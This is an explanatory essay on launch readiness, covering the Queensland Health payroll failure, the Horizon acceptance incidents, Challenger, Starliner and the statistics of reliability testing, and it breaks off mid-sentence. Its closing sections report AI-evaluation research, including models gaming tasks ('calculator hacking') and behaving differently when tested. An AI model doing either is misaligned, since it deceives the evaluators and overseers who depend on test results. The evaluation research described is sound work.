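In his final report, delivered on 27 January 2010, KJ Ross's test manager, Brett Cowan, gave the state two options. It could delay the launch for a full system and integration test, which checks whether all the parts work together, or accept that many more problems would appear in real use. He could not tell how many there would be or how serious. His team had run only 60 percent of the expected scenarios, and those had exposed so many defects that the remaining 40 percent were likely to expose more. Manfield told the inquiry he had not seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

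IBM objected that the raw number of defects was misleading because it included duplicates, false alarms and new requirements. Cowan accepted that about 20 percent were false or duplicates, and IBM's testing manager, Mark Dymock, put the share among Severity 2 defects at 24 percent. Taking a quarter off the total would still leave about 1,800 defects.

IBM also argued that something counted as a defect only if it failed to meet a requirement the customer had communicated. Chesterman accepted that Cowan had used the word more broadly. He also accepted much of IBM's complaint that Queensland Health had told it far too little about how it paid its staff, and he called state officials "grossly negligent" for ignoring limits that IBM had stated clearly. But he approved of Cowan's method of running actual pay cases and checking the results. A nurse who gets the wrong pay is no better off because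 nobody told IBM about the rule. IBM had in any case agreed in 2009 to fix faults that affected pay, without accepting that the contract obliged it to. Dymock conceded that the system probably contained further defects that testing had not found.

Bill Doak, who ran the project for IBM, blamed the delays on constant changes and late information from Queensland Health. According to iTnews' *QLD Health payroll will never be automated*, he testified that IBM had wanted to settle the scope while its customer tried to leave it open. Chesterman concluded that neither side had ever taken effective steps to settle it. He agreed that causes outside the software had contributed to the later pay errors, but rejected IBM's submission that they were the only causes.

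### The old system as a reason to launch

In its response to Cowan, dated 19 February, the directorate acknowledged a risk from the open Severity 2 defects but concluded that delay would be at least as risky, because LATTICE might fail. This was the main defence of nearly every official who gave evidence, and it had a factual basis. CorpTech had kept the unsupported LATTICE software running with its own staff and allowed only critical changes, since any change might destabilise it. Upcoming pay agreements would be hard or impossible to build into it. If LATTICE failed completely, possibly none of the 78,000 employees would be paid, whereas the new system would at least pay most of them something.

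The evidence that LATTICE was about to fail was weaker. A risk assessment of 1 March 2010 listed mostly the same dangers as one from September 2007, and LATTICE had kept paying people in the meantime. Philip Hood, whose team supported LATTICE, said that CorpTech would have had to continue with it if the launch had slipped, though with growing risk. Jones thought LATTICE could possibly last another six months, but she worried that a postponement would really mean two more years of work, and nobody could promise that LATTICE would last that long.

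Other reasons for going ahead had little to do with LATTICE. The March assessment listed contractual difficulties, tired staff and "project exhaustion" across the organisation. Margaret Berenyi, the head of CorpTech and a board member, also cited the A$1 million cost of each month's delay and the small number of suitable launch dates in 2010. These problems were real, but they did not make the software more ready to launch.

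Without deciding that LATTICE was safe, Chesterman held that even a high risk of failure did not excuse officials from weighing Cowan's warning against that risk, or from seriously considering, much earlier, other ways to support the old system. He thought fear of LATTICE had reached "near hysteria" by March. That may be harsh on people who had worked very long hours for months, but he found no evidence that the directorate had given the board a considered set of alternatives.

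On 14 March 2010 the directorate met at 6 a.m. and the board at 7 a.m., by telephone. The directorate's brief stated that the "predefined criteria have been met". Anthony Price, a Queensland Health official who had cleared earlier recommendations to proceed, later said that by then "we could not say 'no' any more", because the project had either met the established criteria or mitigated the risks. Yet the project had met the rule on defects only because the parties had replaced that rule in December.

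A threshold constrains a decision only if the people who want the launch cannot redefine it. Changing the Queensland exit rule took a contract amendment, but that gave little protection because both parties gained from an easier test. A customer does not normally help its supplier to pass, but this one was more afraid of the old system than of the new one. Adrian Shea, who chaired the board, said in his defence that the directorate had more technical expertise and that one could expect the contracting parties to hold each other to adequate performance. Chesterman accepted that the board was entitled to act on advice, but not that this excused its members from making their own enquiries.

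The new system then failed to pay many staff and paid an even larger number incorrectly. iTnews reported more than 35,000 payroll anomalies, and Information Age reports that the state needed 1,000 people to process the fortnightly pay by hand. The inquiry estimated the cost at about A$1.2 billion over the following eight years, as quoted by Ross (2013), the founder of the testing firm. Queensland settled with IBM in September 2010, and IBM agreed to fix some of the defects.

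### Horizon and its acceptance incidents

Horizon recorded transactions at post office counters and produced the cash account in which each branch reported its money. ICL Pathway, later part of Fujitsu, supplied it to Post Office Counters Ltd (POCL), as the Post Office company was then called.

When Horizon appeared to fall short of a contractual criterion, the observer recorded an "acceptance incident". Each form in POCL's *Collection of Acceptance Incident Forms for various incidents* (1999) has a description of the problem, a severity of high, medium, low or none, and spaces for the customer's and supplier's managers to sign. Incident 218, of 19 May 1999, was a complaint that the managers' training course had not equipped people to complete the cash account, a function central to running the network.

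The criterion behind this complaint was that the training should take account of users' experience and "their differing abilities to learn". It appears in an evaluation attached to a letter by McNiven, in *Horizon Incident Number 218*. Unlike Queensland's limit on pay-run times, the criterion contains no number, so the customer and the supplier could in good faith grade the same failure differently.

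Bruce McNiven, the director of the Horizon programme, refused to lower the severity rating from high. POCL had sent its own support staff to help branches in the trial. In a letter included in POCL's *Acceptance Incident Forms re Receipts and Payments Mismatch*, he argued that without them the calls after the first balances would have made the helpdesks ineffective. This is a good reason for keeping the rating, because a trial with extra staff doesn't show how the system would perform without them. McNiven wanted ICL Pathway to deal with the cost of these staff and to include better training in a repair plan.

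This time the customer used its power to block a regrade, which Queensland's officials had not done. But the refusal did not settle whether Horizon should launch. By asking for a repair plan, McNiven also told the supplier how it might resolve the incident.

ICL Pathway had a strong interest in clearing such incidents. Cipione (2022), in his *Expert Report* for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, called them "a gating issue to the financial success of ICL Pathway". He singled out incident 376 as a source of continuing trouble. ICL Pathway's *Acceptance Proposal Acceptance Incident 376* (1999), dated 4 September, lists repairs to the software that collected and balanced the branch accounts.

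Some of these repairs were already in place. The program that collected a branch's data now checked that all the messages had arrived before it started. A branch could restart its balance in a controlled way after a power failure. ICL Pathway had also made a change to stop several balancing processes from running at the same time. Another repair, still under way, would let a branch finish its account even if an item had been withdrawn during the accounting period.

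Accepting a system on the basis of such a plan can be reasonable, and US purchasing rules allow something similar. The customer gets the system sooner, and the supplier has a list of work it must finish. But the list covers only causes that someone has already found. A branch account can also be wrong for an unknown reason, and the way to notice that is to count wrong accounts while the system is in use and set a limit on them. Even this limit depends on who counts the errors and who decides which ones are Horizon's fault. The customer's position also weakens after acceptance, because the customer can no longer refuse the system as a whole and its branches come to depend on the system.

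POCL accepted Horizon later in 1999, and the national rollout began in 2000. Some trial users had already reported serious difficulties. Feedback from the 1999 trial in 300 offices included the warning that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*. Subpostmasters, who run branches and had to answer for their accounts, were struggling to make them balance. Computer Weekly also reported that David Miller, a former Horizon programme director, recalled discussing their severe difficulties that year with the executive of their federation.

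The Post Office later treated Horizon's figures as proof against the subpostmasters. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the first volume of the Inquiry's final report (reported in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The Inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of what they suffered.

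In its closing submissions on this part of the Inquiry, the Post Office urged caution about memories of events many years earlier that no document from the time supported. That is fair, and many witnesses had said the same about their own memories. But this caution does not apply to the incident forms, which date from 1999. Williams disagreed with many of the Post Office's witnesses about what it knew. He was satisfied that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors.

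That first volume, published on 8 July 2025, covers the harm and the compensation. Williams left the question of blame to a later report, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The government's page on the recommendations, Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), did not mention a later volume as of its 13 October 2026 update. The police are investigating separately. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but have warned that this could take up to five years longer without more staff.

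## Why do warnings fail to stop a launch?

Before HealthCare.gov and Phoenix launched, much of the worst news never reached the officials who could have delayed them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is harder to explain, because NASA, the US space agency, was warned directly by Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, but its managers withdrew the recommendation later that evening. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

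The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains testimony from the main people in that evening's discussion. They testified after the accident, with their reputations at stake. They mostly agree on the order of events but disagree about who pressed whom.

### The evening teleconference

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against hot gas. The Rogers Commission concluded that these seals failed in one joint of the right booster. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had feared this since the afternoon before the launch, when they heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. At 8:45 that evening they joined a conference call with managers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttle stood, and at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA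 centre responsible for the boosters.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to close a gap. He later compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Bench tests had given him some confidence that the joint would seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but much less that it would seal in the next 160. He feared that the cold would delay sealing into that second period, when the backup ring might not work either.

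The engineers' charts also covered earlier flights. The coldest was in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease behind it, along more than a fifth of the circumference in one booster and almost a third in the other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F.

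NASA's managers objected that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked gas, at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to predict which flights would leak. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he could not, although he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber recovered its shape. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that nothing in the charts changed the existing reasoning for flying the shuttle. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

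Mulloy also objected that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. With a limit of 53°F, he said, the shuttle might have to wait until April. He had a point, since a criterion should be set beforehand. But according to his testimony to the Rogers Commission, the existing limit of 31°F (−1°C) applied to the temperature of the air, not the joint.

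Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, pointed to another written limit. He understood that the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy answered that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Under that reading, a booster could meet the limit even while its seals froze. McDonald told Mulloy the reading was "asinine", because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours at 100 below zero.

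At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents made the decision without polling the engineers.

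When the company came back on the line, one of the four managers, Joseph Kilminster, called the temperature a concern but the data inconclusive, and recommended launching. The managers had reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. But Marshall had accepted in 1982 that the second ring was no longer a dependable backup once rising pressure had bent the joint. The second ring therefore had to seal early, and the engineers were worried that the cold would slow the sealing. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

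### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly testified that in a readiness review, Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its motor was ready to fly. That evening, he felt, the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund described the same reversal to the Commission: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he had not noticed the reversal until several days later.

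The change in the burden of proof matters because the evidence was inconclusive, as both sides accepted. Inconclusive evidence means waiting if the supplier must show that a launch is safe, but going ahead if it must show that the launch is unsafe. The decision could therefore change without anyone misreading or hiding evidence.

The second standard was also close to impossible to meet. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five of them held. The engineers had evidence of a higher risk, but in that discussion a higher risk did not count as a reason to stop.

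### The flights missing from the comparison

The engineers had stronger evidence than they realized. The managers judged the effect of temperature by comparing only the flights on which the O-rings were damaged. The Rogers Commission plotted these flights by joint temperature and found nothing irregular between 53 and 75°F. Damage had occurred on a few cold flights and a few warm ones, so temperature seemed not to matter.

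This comparison can't show whether damage was more common in the cold, because that depends on how many cold and warm flights came back undamaged. The Commission's second plot included those:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with 15 percent of the warm ones. If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the coldest flight would have a 7/24 chance of damage, the next coldest would then have a 6/23 chance, and so on. The chance of damage on all four would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the results. But the pattern also appears in air temperatures. In the findings printed by the Los Angeles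 Times (1986), every launch below 61°F had damage, compared with four of the 21 at or above it.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression to model the odds of damage as a function of temperature. The model is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*, where *p* is the probability of damage and *T* is the temperature. A negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong evidence of this effect. A University of Waterloo course handout uses the paper's introduction to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

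A damaged O-ring can still seal, so "Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" also had to estimate how often damage would lead to the catastrophic failure of a joint. It put the probability of such a failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature it used for Challenger's launch. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced the estimate to 2 percent or more.

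The 13 percent figure is much less certain than the temperature effect, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. But an engineer could have drawn the full plot by hand that evening and used it to answer the objection about the 75°F flight. Even the lower figure, a 2 percent chance of losing the crew, is one flight in 50, so the joint would still have been dangerous on a warmer morning.

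NASA did not usually ask for such figures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) partly blames the accident on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Yet the night before the launch, NASA's managers criticized Boisjoly for having no numbers.

### Habit or pressure

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the centre, sums up the wider verdict that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

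In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People who repeatedly see a fault cause no disaster come to regard it as normal, and each decision to tolerate a little more of it seems reasonable compared with the last. On her account, the managers at Marshall broke no rules that night, but the standard of acceptable risk they applied had been shifting for years.

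The history of the joint supports her. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one, and NASA's top-level review for the next flight did not mention it. By 1984 Marshall was prepared to accept a loss of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a laboratory test. That left a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, though the latest model had predicted at most 0.070. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which is meant to stop flights until the problem is under control, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

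In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system then listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

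Some engineers had not grown used to the damage. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had called the unchanged design unacceptable in 1977. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling of Thiokol headed a report on the seals with the word "HELP!", and he came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem. But Boisjoly, the launch's fiercest opponent, had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. He objected to going beyond the conditions the shuttle had already survived.

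Vaughan's account explains less well why Thiokol advised against the launch and then recommended it the same evening. The company had no new flights to consider, but it now knew how NASA, its customer, had reacted. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess because NASA found the advice unacceptable. Lund said that Hardy's remark made him wonder what he had missed.

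Some evidence suggests that NASA's pressure did not force Thiokol's reversal. Mulloy denied directing anyone to reconsider, and several witnesses recalled that Kilminster asked for the break. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, though saying otherwise would have meant admitting that he had overruled his engineers to please a client. The managers also had a technical argument, though a weak one. Most importantly, Hardy had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. The company could have stood by its advice, as Anthropic later did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and NASA would probably have waited.

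Years of tolerated damage explain why Marshall saw a warning about the seals as nothing new and expected the engineers to show what was different this time. The customer's displeasure better explains the reversal, and it seems to have worked without any explicit threat.

### Bad news on its way up

The officials with the final say did not hear about Thiokol's concerns. Reinartz decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss whether ships could recover the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but Mulloy did not mention the argument that had just ended. He regarded the seals as a matter for his own level of management, already resolved, and no launch criterion had been violated. Because of the gap in the written criteria, no rule forbade the launch or required Mulloy to report the dispute.

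Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of the objections. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. That is easier to say after an accident, but the Commission also thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

Bad news gets lost in similar ways on software projects. Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed project managers for *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007). The managers' answers implied that they biased 60 percent of their status reports, and were about twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. Managers can also misjudge a project before they report on it, so the researchers modeled both sources of error. They estimated that only 10 to 15 percent of the biased reports were accurate,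 in each case because a pessimistic slant happened to cancel out an overoptimistic judgment. That range depends on the model's assumptions, and the survey depends on managers admitting to bias, which some probably did not do.

People hold back bad news even when they did not cause it. In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologists Rosen and Tesser gave students a telephone message for another participant. The students passed on good news more readily than bad, which the researchers called the mum effect. These students had no career at stake, but a project manager reports to someone who controls promotions and budgets.

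Even a clear report may fail to stop a project. People sometimes keep putting money and effort into a failing course of action, which researchers call escalation of commitment. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30 to 40 percent of software projects escalate to some degree. They also compared how well several theories distinguished escalated projects from the rest. The completion effect, in which people become more motivated to finish as they get closer to a goal, performed best, correctly classifying more than 70 percent of each group. The auditors were judging projects in hindsight, so the study can't prove that this effect caused the escalation. If it did, warnings are least likely to stop a project shortly before launch, when most of the tests finish.

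### Starliner

Decades after Challenger, NASA's investigators found some of the same behaviour around Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew docked after four thrusters recovered. NASA published the investigation on 19 February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

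The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts that thrusters had already failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and that tests before the 2019 flight had shown that heat might push them beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, said that investigators of the earlier failures had often stopped before finding the root cause and either settled for a fix or called the fault an unexplained anomaly. This is close to what Vaughan described.

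The investigators interviewed 66 people and named three root causes. NASA had been too "hands-off" early on to learn enough about the capsule it was accepting, and Boeing's systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range. The third cause was the culture of NASA's commercial crew program, which wanted two successful companies and accepted more risk as a result. The other company, SpaceX, was already flying crews. Witnesses often said that the program's managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA's staff needed their supplier's product to work, as Queensland Health's officials did when they helped IBM to pass.

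The schedule also added pressure. Over five years, the Starliner program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. A launch that always seems a few months away leaves little time for long repairs. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports more than 30 launch attempts and quotes a finding of "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". HealthCare.gov's managers, by contrast, had a single date that they thought they could not move.

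While the capsule was docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in it. Some of those involved felt that NASA had to show the craft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had felt that the burden of proof was similarly reversed in 1986. One interviewee compared arguing the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports accounts of ignored dissent and berated safety engineers. These are recollections from a bitter dispute, and Isaacman was criticising decisions made under his predecessor. However, NASA accepted the report as final even though it assigns much of the blame to the agency.

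This time the sceptics won. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Another thruster failed on Starliner's flight home, which left no backup for one axis of control. According to the investigators, losing the remaining thruster would have meant the loss of any crew aboard.

Waiting was easier for NASA with Starliner than it had been on the night before the Challenger launch. The astronauts were safe on the station, engineers had weeks to test thrusters on the ground, and a second spacecraft could bring the crew home. That spacecraft existed because NASA had wanted two providers, and the same aim had made the agency too tolerant of Starliner's faults.

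NASA was slower to call the Starliner flight a mishap. Its outside safety panel argued that declaring one soon after docking would have made it much clearer who should decide on the crew's return. According to WOGX's *Boeing Starliner*, Isaacman acknowledged that NASA should have made the designation earlier and that there had been internal pressure to keep Boeing on track. He said NASA would fly no more crews on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. He declined to commit to a date because he did not want "endless target launch dates" that the agency could not meet.

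## Can readiness be measured objectively?

Better numbers would have helped Roger Boisjoly argue against the Challenger launch the night before, but no calculation could have established how much risk of death the seven crew members should face.

Testers can measure how many faults they have found, how much load a system handles and how often it fails per use, but not how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. Even these measurements depend on judgement, because someone must first define what counts as a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter rule for scoring an AI model's answers gives a higher measured rate of harm for the same model. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, which may have an interest in more testing, but the mathematics is standard and easy to check.

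### What the usual criteria measure

A cap on open defects is easy to state, but a team may have few open defects because it has run few tests. Test coverage, the share of the code or written requirements that the team has tested, partly corrects for this. Low coverage is good evidence that testing is unfinished, as with the Phoenix functions that nobody tested. But code that ran correctly once can fail on different data, so high coverage is weaker evidence that the software works.

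A load test comes closest to an objective measurement. Testers add simulated users until the system slows down or fails. But someone has to forecast the traffic first, and HealthCare.gov had five times as many simultaneous visitors on its first day as CMS had anticipated. A site that passed a load test based on that forecast could still have failed.

Reliability growth models use the times between failures during testing to estimate how reliable software has become as programmers fix it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied one to a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total test time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the rare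 ones remain. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Most of these models also assume that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a worse fault.

An error budget applies once the system is live. The operator sets a target, for example that 99.9 percent of requests succeed each month, and treats the other 0.1 percent as an allowance for failures. When the allowance is used up, the team stops releasing changes and works on reliability. This suits a staged release, since the operator can make wider access depend on how well the system worked for the first users. But those users have to experience the failures before the operator can count them, and in a simple budget a slow page and a lost payment each count as one failure.

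### What a clean test proves

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses and trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make that result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they cannot reject, called the 95 percent upper bound, is where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

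Medical researchers have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50.

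To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure (29,956 by Kaur's exact calculation). If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in total to show the same thing. If programmers then repair the fault, the system is strictly speaking a new one, and testers must restart the count.

Suppose the system is an online assistant used 30 million times a day. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 3,000 failures daily. The 30,000 trials are about as many uses as the assistant gets in a minute and a half. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about 90 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of real use. Whether 3,000 daily failures are tolerable depends on how serious they are, since few people would care about clumsy sentences but that many wrong doses of medicine would be a disaster.

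The trials also have to be independent, and test cases often are not. Testers commonly write many variants of the same question, and a model that answers one correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. If a test has 25 variants of each question, and the correlation between results on variants of the same question is just 0.1, the test contains about 29 percent of the information its size suggests. The 30,000 trials would then provide as much information as roughly 8,800 independent ones.

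### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

For some systems, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

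*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait to see one failure would be about 1.1 million years with a single copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

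Reliability growth models do not shorten testing time enough to make it practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers have also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. If the versions failed independently, three moderately reliable programs could make one extremely reliable system, since two would rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more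 often than independence would predict.

The obstacle is partly how often the system acts. A flight-control system processes ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing for the same target, if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. They add that few systems that control physical processes in real time are like this.

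Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, and the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on another billion.

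Prior knowledge, such as how the developer's earlier systems performed, justifies only limited confidence. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably last a million hours must have been almost as confident of that before the test.

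Some software has been extremely reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can know that software is this reliable only after very long use. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

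Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but stood by their main conclusion. They wrote that once a simulation is long enough, the main doubt is whether testers can trust the simulator and the method for judging whether the system's outputs are correct. They also objected to readers attributing to them a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000. How much anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

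According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods, and it asked for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini found this unsatisfactory because nobody had shown that good practice produces the required reliability.

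### Tests that resemble real use

All of these calculations assume that the test cases represent real use. A program's reliability can vary greatly between sites, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Kaur states that a test without failures sets no upper limit on the harm in real use unless something links the two. Every failure could lie in tasks that the test barely covered. AI models that behave differently when tested weaken the link further.

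Testers can correct for a mismatch between the test and real use if they know its size. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each result by how common the task is in real use compared with the test. If long tasks make up 10 percent of the test but 40 percent of real use, a failure on a long task counts four times. But for a new system, or an old one with a new customer, often nobody knows how common long tasks will be in real use.

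OpenAI has tried to get realistic test cases from its existing users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within two to five times the rate they later measured in use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low: they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a way of gaming tasks called calculator hacking, and later measured 35.2. For an assistant with 30 million daily uses, that would be about 500 cases a day at the predicted rate and more than 10,000 at the measured rate.

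Most of the error came from differences between the replay and the live system, such as which tools the model could use. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering may help. The researchers left out conversations from business accounts and from customers who connect their own software to the model, so the forecasts provide little evidence about a public body that uses the model in either way.

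Forecasting can also extend the results of a small test to a larger number of uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each question, even if it usually refused. They then extrapolated from the riskiest of 900 test questions to the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This method gets more information from each trial than counting failures does, because it also uses near misses. But it assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, and a forecast within a factor of ten may not be precise enough to settle a close decision.

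### Release now or wait

Even with perfect measurements, someone must still decide whether to release the system. The simplest rule is to release now if the expected harm from releasing is less than the harm from waiting. For a system with *N* uses a day, a failure rate *p* and an average harm *h* per failure, that means releasing if *N* × *p* × *h* is less than *W*, the harm from each day's delay. The rule assumes that the team would use the delay to remove the failures. If the delay would remove only half of them, only half of the harm counts as a reason to wait.

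Take the invented assistant again, after 30,000 clean trials. The agency that ordered it and a group representing its users both accept the test results. By the formula for a developer's record, an observer with no prior opinion should expect about one failure in 30,000 uses, or 1,000 a day. The two parties could then calculate as follows:

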